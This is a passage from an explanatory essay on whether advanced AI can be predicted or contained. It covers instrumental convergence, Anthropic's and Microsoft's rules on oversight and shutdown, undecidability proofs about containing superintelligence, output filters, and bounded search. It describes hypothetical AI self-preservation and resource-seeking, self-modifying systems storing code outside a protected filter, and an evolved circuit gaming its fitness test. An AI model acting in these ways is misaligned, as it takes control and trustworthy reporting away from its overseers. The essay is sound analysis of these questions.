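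Strictly speaking, then, her beliefs contradict each other. She is still better off keeping both, because her forecast of the result contains information that her move forecasts lack. She may be right that Deep Blue plays her 2% moves about 2% of the time. What she can't see is that it plays them when they are good. If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, describes a surprising move from a stronger player as a new fact about the consequences of rules one already knew. (The site accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.)

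### Thermostats and the intentional stance

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines on target, suggests that it is ordinary for a system to produce predictable results through unpredictable actions. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, they can predict the temperature of the room for as long as the heating works. They can't predict when the heating will switch on, because this depends on the weather and on how many people will be in the room. The temperature stays steady because the switching varies with these conditions. Any system that measures how far it is from a target and acts to close the gap will behave like this.

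The thermostat comparison explains the drive to the airport very well, but it explains chess less well. The thermostat's owner can't predict the switching because she doesn't know the weather. If she had an accurate record of the room's heat losses, she could work it out. The passenger similarly lacks a map. But in chess the whole position is visible, and an amateur can study it all day without finding Kasparov's move. She lacks ability, which is harder to supply than information. The thermostat does still show that people can be confident of a result without foreseeing the actions that lead to it, and that they don't need a special theory of intelligence to have that confidence.

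The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a more general account of this kind of prediction, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971), which used a chess-playing computer as its main example. Someone predicting the computer's moves could take what he called the physical stance and work out what the electricity in its circuits will do. With the design stance, they would ignore the physics and assume the program works as designed, much as people predict an alarm clock without opening it. Both methods take far too much work for a good chess program. With the intentional stance, they would treat the machine as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett thought this was a human player's best hope of anticipating a strong program.

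In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett imagined a Martian who can predict every event on Earth by tracking individual particles. The Martian and a human hear a woman answer the phone and learn that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an immense calculation and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

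Dennett applied the intentional stance to a thermostat, though it helps little there because the design is so simple. It helps a lot with a chess engine, but the amateur can use it only to predict that Deep Blue will play a good move. She still has to work out which moves are good. If she can't, she can only forecast the result, which is Vingean uncertainty again. The method also assumes that the agent pursues reasonably consistent goals, and researchers have to measure that consistency in current AI models rather than take it for granted.

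### What a forecast of the result requires

Forecasting a result in this way requires knowing the agent's goal. If Kasparov wanted his young nephew to beat him at chess, the usual forecast would be badly wrong, even though his skill had not changed. If the friend with the car secretly wants Yudkowsky to stay another day, he can use his knowledge of the city to miss the airport without arousing suspicion. *If Anyone Builds It* applies the chess argument to superintelligent AI and concludes that greater intelligence makes it easier to predict that a system will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward." That forecast is only as informative as our knowledge of the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares have no doubt that superintelligent AI would be good at achieving its goals, and they expect it to be extremely dangerous.

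The agent must also be competent at the task in question. The friend has to know this city, and a world chess champion who had just arrived would be no help. A record of success is usually the best evidence of competence, but it covers only the kinds of task people have tested the agent on. This makes forecasts harder for general systems, which people will use for tasks nobody has tried before.

Finally, the agent must not face a stronger opponent. Kasparov beat Deep Blue by four points to two in 1996 and lost to an improved version by three and a half to two and a half in 1997. He was world champion during both matches and wanted to win both. A forecaster who looked only at his goal and his skill would have predicted two wins and been wrong about the second match. For an AI system, the opponent could be another AI, a competitor, or a security team that wants to stop it.

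We can correctly predict the result an agent will achieve without knowing which limits it will respect along the way. Yudkowsky can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether his friend will drive through red lights to get there. In chess, the rules set those limits. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a top program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program has no means of doing so. A general system that can send emails, run code and spend money has many more means, so its developers need some other reason to expect it to stay within limits.

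### When the goal is unknown

An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can't forecast the result, but may still be able to infer something about the means. In an example from Arbital, we find a giant alien machine. If it contains superconducting cables, we can guess that they move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Some means are useful for so many ends that we might expect to see them whatever the end is, an idea called instrumental convergence.

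Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that a wide range of intelligent agents, including advanced AI, would probably try to continue existing, keep the same goal, improve their abilities and gain resources, because doing so makes them more likely to achieve almost any final goal. If he is right, people can predict an important part of an AI's behaviour without knowing its outputs or its goal. This prediction is worrying because people need resources too and want to be able to switch the AI off.

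The main objection is that a means can be useful for most goals without any particular system pursuing it. Chess pieces help with nearly every plan, so an amateur can guess that Kasparov won't give away his queen. Yudkowsky counts this among his less reliable guesses, since Kasparov may have seen a reason for a sacrifice. In antichess, where the first player to lose all their pieces wins, the amateur should guess the opposite. Likewise, an AI assistant whose only aim is to finish a spreadsheet by five o'clock has little use for extra computing power. Developers have a lot of influence over their system's goals, so a claim about most possible goals may not apply to the goals that training produces.

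The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that the claim is weaker than it looks even for goals picked at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to ask which choices a rational agent with random desires would tend to favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open, but no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including gaining resources.

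Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that companies want agents that will run large projects for months, and that an agent with an ambitious, open-ended goal can nearly always use more money or computing power. This seems right, but it leaves open whether training produces agents with such goals or agents that aim to finish a limited task in an acceptable way. No argument about goals in general can settle that question. Instrumental convergence is a reason to watch for certain kinds of behaviour, but it is a much weaker basis for prediction than the known goal and long record behind the forecast that Kasparov will win.

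### Rules or judgement

Companies that build general models can try to make them predictable by writing rules for particular circumstances, or by giving them a stable purpose and letting them work out what it requires. Rules make outputs easier to foresee. A purpose may work better in situations the rules don't cover, but it only helps people predict the result and not each step, just as Yudkowsky can predict that his friend will drive him to the airport without knowing which turns the friend will take.

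Anthropic mostly chose the second approach for its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution", a long document that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving from training on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to teaching the model why it should act in certain ways.

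Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules are more transparent and predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new situations, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability."

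Anthropic gives two reasons for accepting this drawback. One is that Claude is highly capable, and people trust experienced professionals to use their judgement without working through a checklist. The other is that Anthropic believes teaching Claude even a narrow habit can change its broader picture of what kind of entity it is. For example, developers might train it always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this would not help the person. Claude might learn from this that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to, and act accordingly in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

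This second reason is an argument about predictability. If Askell and Carlsmith are right, an unexplained rule makes Claude's output easier to predict in the cases it covers but makes its behaviour harder to predict everywhere else. They describe this as Anthropic's present understanding and support it with an illustration, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. The comparison with professionals is also weaker than it sounds, because employers know a good deal about what human professionals want before hiring one.

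The constitution contains some firm rules. Askell and Carlsmith think rules make most sense when mistakes would do severe damage, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack, for instance. They also want Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident that doing so would be right. Imperfect training might have given it harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and this behaviour should hold even then. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that many parts of the document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but also finds concrete guidance in its worked examples, ranked priorities and hard constraints.

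Microsoft put more weight on rules in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers its own MAI models and opened for public consultation on September 14, 2026. Reece (2026) quotes the code's opening premise that "people matter more than AI." MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports the forecast behind it, that superintelligent systems will outperform people at most tasks within a decade and that controlling them will be one of humanity's greatest challenges. Microsoft therefore starts from the need for people to stay in charge of something more capable than they are, whereas Anthropic's case for judgement starts from what a capable model can be trusted to work out.

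According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a model under the code must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide what it has done from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without new authorisation. Text in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority over it by default. The code outranks the instructions of the business using the model, which outrank the preferences of that business's users.

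Suppose a company has an AI agent back up its files overnight and stop at six in the morning. At six the backup is 98% complete, and an incomplete copy is useless. If the agent follows Microsoft's stopping rule, it will predictably stop, and the company may be left without a backup. If the agent works purely from its understanding of what the company wants, the company can expect it to try to protect the files, but can't be sure whether it will stop, carry on or wake somebody up. An auditor could check in a minute from the activity log whether the first agent followed its rule, but if the second agent carried on, the auditor would have to judge whether that was wise.

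The two documents overlap more than this example suggests. Anthropic's demand that Claude respect oversight would also push it towards stopping, at least if someone told it to. Microsoft's rules also need some judgement to apply. The code requires a model to fail at its task if success would "meaningfully" violate it, so somebody, or the model itself, has to decide what counts as meaningful.

That clause makes it somewhat less certain that a model will achieve the result, but more certain that it will stay within its limits. A driver who would rather miss a flight than run a red light is slightly less likely to reach the airport on time, but much more likely to stop at the lights. It is unknown whether Microsoft's models will behave this way, since the company was not yet training them on the draft in September and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic does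 train Claude on its constitution, but warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals."

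## Has it been proved that a smarter system cannot be predicted?

Several authors have published proofs that people cannot predict a sufficiently intelligent AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the shortest in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He supposes that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can predict the decisions.

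This is the argument from superior performance with intelligence in place of performance, and it has the same limit. The person must predict at least one decision incorrectly, but she may predict the rest correctly.

Suppose a system answers 95 out of 100 separate yes-or-no questions correctly, and the best a person can do is 80. She could submit her forecasts of the system's answers as her own. Each wrong forecast would lower her score by at most one mark from the system's 95, so at least 15 forecasts must be wrong. She might still forecast the other 85 correctly, since many of them will be easy. In general, if the system's lead is $G$ and each wrong forecast loses her at most $c$, she must make at least $G/c$ errors. In chess, one mistake can lose the game, so this minimum may be a single error.

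The proof also assumes, without enough support, that anyone who can predict a system must be as smart as it is. Someone who works through GPT-4's arithmetic by hand, or runs a second copy of the model, can predict its next token without being as smart as the model. Yampolskiy could fix the proof by requiring the predictor to work unaided and as fast as the system, but the proof would then not cover a company that tests a model before release, because the company has computers, copies of the model and usually some weeks to use them.

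Yampolskiy claims less than his title suggests. He says that his result allows statistical predictions that are better than guessing, and that people can make some predictions about the AIs they design. He also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportionate to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but this can't hold in every case. Once a checkers program plays perfectly, for example, making it smarter gives it no better moves to surprise anyone with.

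### Does a predictor need the whole world model?

A 2023 version of the argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. An agent that acts well in many situations needs a *world model*, an internal means of predicting the results of its actions. It uses this model to estimate the value of each available action, and picks the one with the highest estimate. More intelligent agents have better world models. Predicting such an agent would mean reproducing its model, which a less intelligent predictor cannot do because its own model is worse.

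One objection to the argument is that a predictor might make up for a cruder model with a faster or simpler algorithm. The argument includes a response to this, that smarter agents will usually be efficient as well, which is plausible. But the response leaves out how much less information an action contains than the model behind it. For example, a meteorologist may have an excellent model of the atmosphere, but her neighbour can still look at the dark clouds and predict that she will take an umbrella.

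Let $Q(a)$ be the value the agent assigns to action $a$, and suppose the predictor's estimate of that value is never off by more than $\epsilon$. If the agent's favourite action beats every alternative by more than $2\epsilon$, the predictor will identify it correctly, because the errors are too small to change which action ranks first. A predictor with a worse model than the agent's can therefore sometimes still predict what the agent will do. This result helps little when the agent knows about something the predictor has never thought of, because $\epsilon$ is then large.

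In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind work out when an observer can predict an agent without any knowledge of its world model. They assume the agent maximises a known measure of success and has correct beliefs about what its decisions do in a familiar environment. The environment then changes. They call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

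In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure affects. Both the AI and the observer know how patients with each level of blood pressure have responded. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. People whose pressure is naturally at that level may respond differently from people whose pressure a drug has put there, so the old data don't determine how well each treatment will now work. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit those data equally well. For patients on the second drug, the treatments have success rates of 20% and 80% in one model, and 80% and 40% in the other. The AI might be using either model, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

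The observer can predict better if the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and treatment A helped 80 of those 90 while treatment B helped 30. The AI could believe anything about how the other ten would respond. But even if it thinks A would help none of them and B would help them all, it would expect A to help 80 patients in total and B to help 40. The observer can be certain that the AI will not choose B, without knowing which world model the AI has.

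At the other extreme, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter what earlier data the observer has. So prediction from behaviour alone can be impossible, but this has little to do with the AI being smarter. Even an observer of unlimited intelligence couldn't rule out any decision, because it would still lack information about what the AI believes.

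### Checking every program

Computer scientists have proved that some kinds of prediction are impossible. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program $H$ could. Somebody could then write a second program, $P$, that runs $H$ on $P$'s own code, then loops forever if $H$ predicts that $P$ will stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that $P$ will loop forever. $H$ would be wrong about $P$ either way.

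In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never prints the letter X" is one such property, and so is "never harms anyone" if someone can define harm precisely enough.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these results to AI, and their paper attracted a lot of press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. They suppose that someone has a perfect checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, which returns "true" exactly when program $R$ will harm people after receiving the input $D$, a description of the state of the world. They then define a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program $T$ and input $I$, runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, and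 afterwards carries out an instruction that harms people. If $T$ never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction, so

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A containment system that blocks harmful programs and allows all others would need this checker, so it is impossible too. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that someone watching a containment algorithm would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped to contain the AI.

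The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that works on every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, add that by the same reasoning no general method can tell whether a program works as a calculator, yet engineers have built reliable calculators.

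An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now supports this reply. To show how hard containment would be, they pointed to the five-state Turing machines, about 40 of which seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. Mathematicians have since settled whether each five-state machine halts, with the computer-checked proof described earlier, though the general problem remains undecidable.

A checker can be useful without answering every question. Rice's theorem allows one that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it returns "safe". Operators could then run only the programs it certifies as safe. They would lose nothing useful by rejecting HaltHarm, but they would also have to reject some harmless programs. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such a checker could certify any AI worth having.

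Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its input could be as complicated as the world. They consider formal verification, which means proving that software has a stated property, too restricted for machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so engineers could build even a superhuman AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can simulate any program, yet we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

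CSER's answer is slightly dated because AI agents now routinely run code, including code written by strangers. An agent that ran any code it received, for as long as the code took, would fit Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption fairly well. A time limit removes the theoretical problem, because running a program for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour, even though no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop.

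### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such limits into AI systems from the start. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all and judge each output. Whether the network ever misbehaves is therefore decidable, although even 25 characters of text allow about $10^{60}$ inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may be impractical to answer, and that a system that always stops may still be badly aligned.

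Their more practical suggestion is to add a filter, a second program that checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any that fail with a harmless dummy. This guarantees that every output of the filtered system passes the check, so the remaining difficulty is writing a check that recognises harm.

Agents complicate this because they call a model repeatedly in a loop, which may never end even if each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state. They also suggest a reward of the form $R(s) - C(t)$, in which the penalty $C$ for running for time $t$ eventually exceeds any reward $R$ for reaching a state $s$. The counter is the stronger guarantee because it cuts off the computation of any agent, while the penalty works only if training has produced an agent that responds to it.

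Their conclusion needs slightly more than a guarantee that the program stops. For any program $T$, we can write another that accepts a number $n$, runs $T$ for $n$ steps, and prints "bad" if $T$ has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. The new program stops on every input, but to know whether it will ever print "bad", we would have to know whether $T$ ever stops. Avoiding undecidability therefore requires a limit on the size of the input as well as on the running time. Melo and colleagues' neural network has both limits, as does any real computer.

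Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the problem remains even if a system is guaranteed to halt. He grants that someone could check one fixed, finite system exhaustively, even if this would take impossibly long. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a given property holds for all finite systems, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a safety guarantee has to cover whichever system a self-modifying AI becomes next.

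He also considers self-modification, which he models as a rule that turns each program into a successor. He proves that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor will have the same safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

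This conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which applies only if $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. In Gumbau Mezquita's illustration, a program is safe if it answers every input, and $\Phi$ produces a successor that answers only the input 0. Suppose $\Phi$ instead produces a successor that gives the old answer plus one. The program will never stop changing, but a one-line proof shows that every successor of a safe program will be safe. The theorem is therefore no argument against an AI that can rewrite everything except a filter on its outputs, if its designers can really protect the filter.

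Yampolskiy doubts that they can. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case from a podcast interview. One premise is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees about the original program would not apply. This is a serious engineering objection, but it doesn't prove that protection is impossible. His comparison of permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine doesn't prove it either. The laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but the premise about AI is that nobody has yet kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

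### No shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a different reason for thinking that AI will keep surprising us. Many systems are *computationally irreducible*, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is, in effect, to go through all the same steps. This follows from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are capable of equally sophisticated computation. Human brains and computers are among these systems, so neither can generally predict the others without going through the steps. Wolfram applies this to AI predictors as well in *Can AI Solve Science?*, so a smarter machine would not make the prediction any easier.

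Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that if an AI or its environment is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that the AI will never do anything bad, and there will always be a "possibility of surprise". He says the only systematic way to avoid this is to build an AI that can't use the full power of computation.

Wolfram's principle is a broad hypothesis about nature that he has not proved. Even if it is true, it rules out only shortcuts, so a tester can still run a copy of the system on a faster computer.

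Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict without following every step. One example is his rule 30, which generates rows of black and white cells. Each cell's colour depends on the three cells nearest to it in the row above. If the first row has a single black cell, the column below it looks so random that programmers have used it to generate random numbers. But the leftmost black cell moves exactly one place to the left in every row, because the rule turns a cell black when the three cells above it are white, white and black, from left to right, and those are always the colours at the left edge.

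Larger patterns can be predictable too. Yampolskiy quotes work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied systems of this kind. They merged neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a rule that described how the blocks would change. For some irreducible systems, they found a rule simple enough to let them predict the blocks' behaviour, though it left out the small-scale detail. Similarly, we can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

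For AI safety, it matters whether "never does anything bad" belongs in a predictable pocket. Wolfram gives no reason to think it always will. Designers may be able to make narrower properties predictable, much as the designer of a chess engine ensures that its moves are legal. Wolfram's example of using a complicated system for a simple purpose is a donkey, which can pull a cart despite everything going on inside it.

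Wolfram and Yudkowsky returned to irreducibility repeatedly when they debated AI risk on a podcast in November 2024. It settled little between them, because Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on predicting an AI's steps. He expects a powerful AI with the wrong goals to achieve them and kill everyone in the process, just as he can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without predicting each move. Wolfram did not see why an arbitrary goal should usually be lethal, though he said at the end that he could be convinced. If irreducibility rules out a guarantee that AI will be safe, it also rules out a guarantee of disaster for the same reason, though both sides can still argue about probabilities.

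### Can an AI predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is too general to show much about any particular AI, and they offer another based on the experience of making up one's mind. Before weighing the reasons for and against something, a person can't be certain what she will decide, and they assume that the same is true of any intelligent system. If a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether an AI's behaviour would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation before deliberating. Their assumption rules this out, so no such algorithm can exist.

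But predicting whether an AI will act safely is different from predicting what it will decide. A judge in a country without the death penalty knows before a trial that she will not sentence the defendant to death, even though she still has to work out the sentence. An AI whose software blocks certain actions could likewise know that it won't take them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that harm is much harder to define than a list of sentences. That is true, but defining harm would be difficult even if self-prediction were easy.

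A more precise version of the argument doesn't rely on any view of deliberation. Suppose an AI can see a forecast of its choice between A and B, and always picks the other option from the one forecast. No forecast it sees can be right, for the same reason that $H$ fails on the program that contradicts it.

The predictor could keep the forecast secret, but the AI might work it out by running the same algorithm, if it had enough time. If the AI has one minute to decide and the algorithm takes an hour on the fastest available computer, the AI can't finish running it before choosing. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider predictors more complex than the AI, and worry that they would be intelligent too and need predictors of their own. They regard a "stupid but complex" predictor as hypothetical, but a chess endgame database already is one within its small domain. It is enormous, gives the result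 of perfect play from every position it covers, and can do nothing else.

Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to defeat. Let $p$ be the announced probability that the AI will choose A, and let $g(p)$ be the probability that it does choose A after seeing the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

$$g(p) = p$$

and if $g$ is continuous, some value of $p$ always satisfies this. For instance, an AI that responds by choosing A with probability $1 - p$ makes a forecast of 50% exactly right. The economist Herbert Simon made this point in 1954 about published election forecasts that influence voters. An AI could still defeat every announcement if its response jumped, so that it always chose A when the forecast was below 50% and always chose B otherwise.

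Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument does not cover probabilistic forecasts, since a person can be quite confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They want any such forecast to come with a provable margin of error, and say that no reliable method provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. They also cite the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which they take to mean that anything controlling an AI must have the same structure as the AI, and so be about as complex and as much in need of control. The theorem requires only that a regulator's responses correspond to the states of the system, and many states can share one response. A thermostat responds to every possible temperature with either "on" or "off", and is far less complex than the air in the room.

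*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) describes a related limit. In a chaotic environment, where small errors grow quickly, an agent can't in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will remain accurate. Here too, "in general" means that no method works for every environment. Weather is chaotic, but forecasters use the accuracy of their past forecasts to estimate how many days ahead they can predict reliably.

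### What survives

It is a theorem that no general method can predict every action of every system, so faster computers or better predictors will not change this. The theorem also applies to a single system that will run any program it is given for any length of time. A perfect copy of a finite, deterministic system could in principle correctly predict that system's actions over a limited period, though perhaps not in time or at a reasonable cost.

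The theorem has little to do with intelligence. HaltHarm is two instructions long, and rule 30 fits in a table with eight entries. Among the arguments that link unpredictability to greater intelligence, only the one from superior performance is sound, and it guarantees only that a predictor who can't match the system will make at least one mistake.

None of this shows that prediction is feasible for the AI that companies are building. CSER warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use an advanced AI, and a developer can't meet it by finding a flaw in a proof that prediction is impossible.

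## What is the difference between bounded and unbounded search?

In an *unbounded search*, a system may select any action or means that serves its goal, while in a *bounded search* someone has set a limit in advance. The undecidability proofs apply to systems that may run any program for any length of time. Real systems have limits, and designers can add more. People use "bounded" for at least four different limits, and a limit that makes a system easier to predict may do little to make it less harmful.

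### Four kinds of bound

Designers can limit which outputs a system can produce, as they do when they give a chess engine a list of legal moves. An observer can then rule out any output not on the list. This also prevents harm if every output on the list is harmless, but a short list isn't necessarily safe. The controller of a railway crossing has only two outputs, raising the barrier and lowering it, and raising it at the wrong moment can kill someone.

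A limit on effort, such as ten seconds of computing per move, does little to help us predict what a system will do. It can even make prediction harder, because an engine on a faster computer will look further ahead in its ten seconds and may choose a different move. A system with limited effort can also be very capable. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the best program possible for its machine and its environment. Such an agent can fall well short of perfect play and still beat every human. Limiting effort reduces harm mainly by making a system less capable, but some harmful actions take very little computing to find.

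Designers can also limit how far a system departs from familiar actions. For example, they might restrict a warehouse robot to movements close to those that human operators have demonstrated. This makes the robot much easier to predict, since anyone who has watched the operators can guess roughly what it will do. The limit prevents harm only if those movements are safe in the current situation, which they may not be if somebody is standing where a shelf used to be.

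Limiting a system's effects limits harm directly. Suppose a company lets a coding agent change files in one folder and blocks its access to everything else. The agent may write code that nobody would have predicted, but the worst it can do is ruin the folder, at least until someone runs the code elsewhere. The difficulty is stating the limit, because an instruction such as "don't upset the customers" has no boundary as clear as a folder's.

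### Noughts and crosses, chess and everything else

There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, and a computer can search all of them almost instantly. A perfect player is still not completely predictable, because all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play and the player might choose any of them. But the player cannot find a strategy that a careful opponent has missed.

Chess is finite too. A game ends automatically once both sides have made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so there is a longest possible game, and an unimaginably large computer could search every possible game. For any real player, though, chess is a rich domain. *Rich domain*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, adds the condition that the known rules must not let us easily prove that some event can't happen. Chess only partly meets this condition, because even a beginner can prove that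 a bishop on a light square will never reach a dark one, though nobody can easily prove that a complicated position is safe from attack.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that a large domain is rich only if extra computing power also helps. A safe with a 100-digit combination has $10^{100}$ possible codes, but if a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, a brilliant burglar who can only guess does no better than a stupid one.

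A real burglar could drill through the door, or bribe the owner. Open-ended action in the world has no list of options at all. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes this point with a game of chess between two players in a room. One of them could annoy the other, drug them, swap the pieces while they look away, bribe the referee, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. None of these was open to Deep Blue, which could steer nothing but a chessboard, as If Anyone Builds It notes in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*

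An AI agent built on a language model produces tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can write only a finite number of messages of a given length. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{5000}$ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. But nobody has a list of everything these messages could bring about, because the same agent can write a poem, a bank transfer or a computer program, and the effects of each depend on who or what receives it.

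A finite search can therefore be unpredictable, but chess shows that it can still be safe. The designers of chess engines could not foresee the moves and did not need to, because every legal move is harmless. If someone connected an engine to a dam so that each knight move opened a floodgate, its moves would be just as predictable as before, but the engine would be deadly. A much milder case occurred at a Moscow tournament in July 2022, when a chess-playing robot gripped its seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it. The robot's outputs included the movements of a mechanical arm, which the rules of chess do not limit.

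### Options nobody imagined

Arbital uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases in which people can't imagine all of an agent's options, so the agent may do something they never considered. This usually happens because the agent is more capable than they are. But a system that is worse than people at most tasks can also be uncontainable if its search includes strategies they would never have thought of.

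In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its winning option even if we saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, without an explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would work, because it depends on how a fluid's boiling point changes with pressure, which nobody knew about at the time.

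Chess doesn't produce the strong form, because the players know all the rules. A grandmaster who is baffled by an engine's move can often play through the next few moves and see why it was good. Biology and human psychology are different, because we know only some of their rules.

This affects how people should write bounds, because a list of permitted actions excludes even those its writers failed to imagine, while a list of forbidden actions covers only what they thought of. For example, if an 11th-century town had tried to ban the cooling of houses by prohibiting ice, fans and river water, the ban would not have covered air conditioners. The legal moves in a chess engine are a list of permitted actions, which is a large part of why that bound works so well.

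### The oscillator that was a radio

Even a list of permitted actions describes a system in its designers' terms, while the system is a physical machine in a room. Some of the best evidence that this matters comes from digital evolution, in which a computer generates random designs and scores each one with a formula called a fitness function. It copies the high scorers with random changes and repeats the process, often for thousands of generations. The algorithm contains no knowledge of the problem, so superior intelligence can't explain any surprises.

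Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out and gave the algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that half of the 20 runs succeeded. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

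Two features of the scoring made this possible. Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. The test also sampled each circuit for only about two milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable for that long. The metal tracks printed on the board, which Layzell had put there as wiring, served as an aerial. The fitness function gave no credit for frequency at or below 60 cycles a second, so that 50-cycle hum from the British mains would not be mistaken for an oscillator's output, but Layzell had not anticipated the radio signals.

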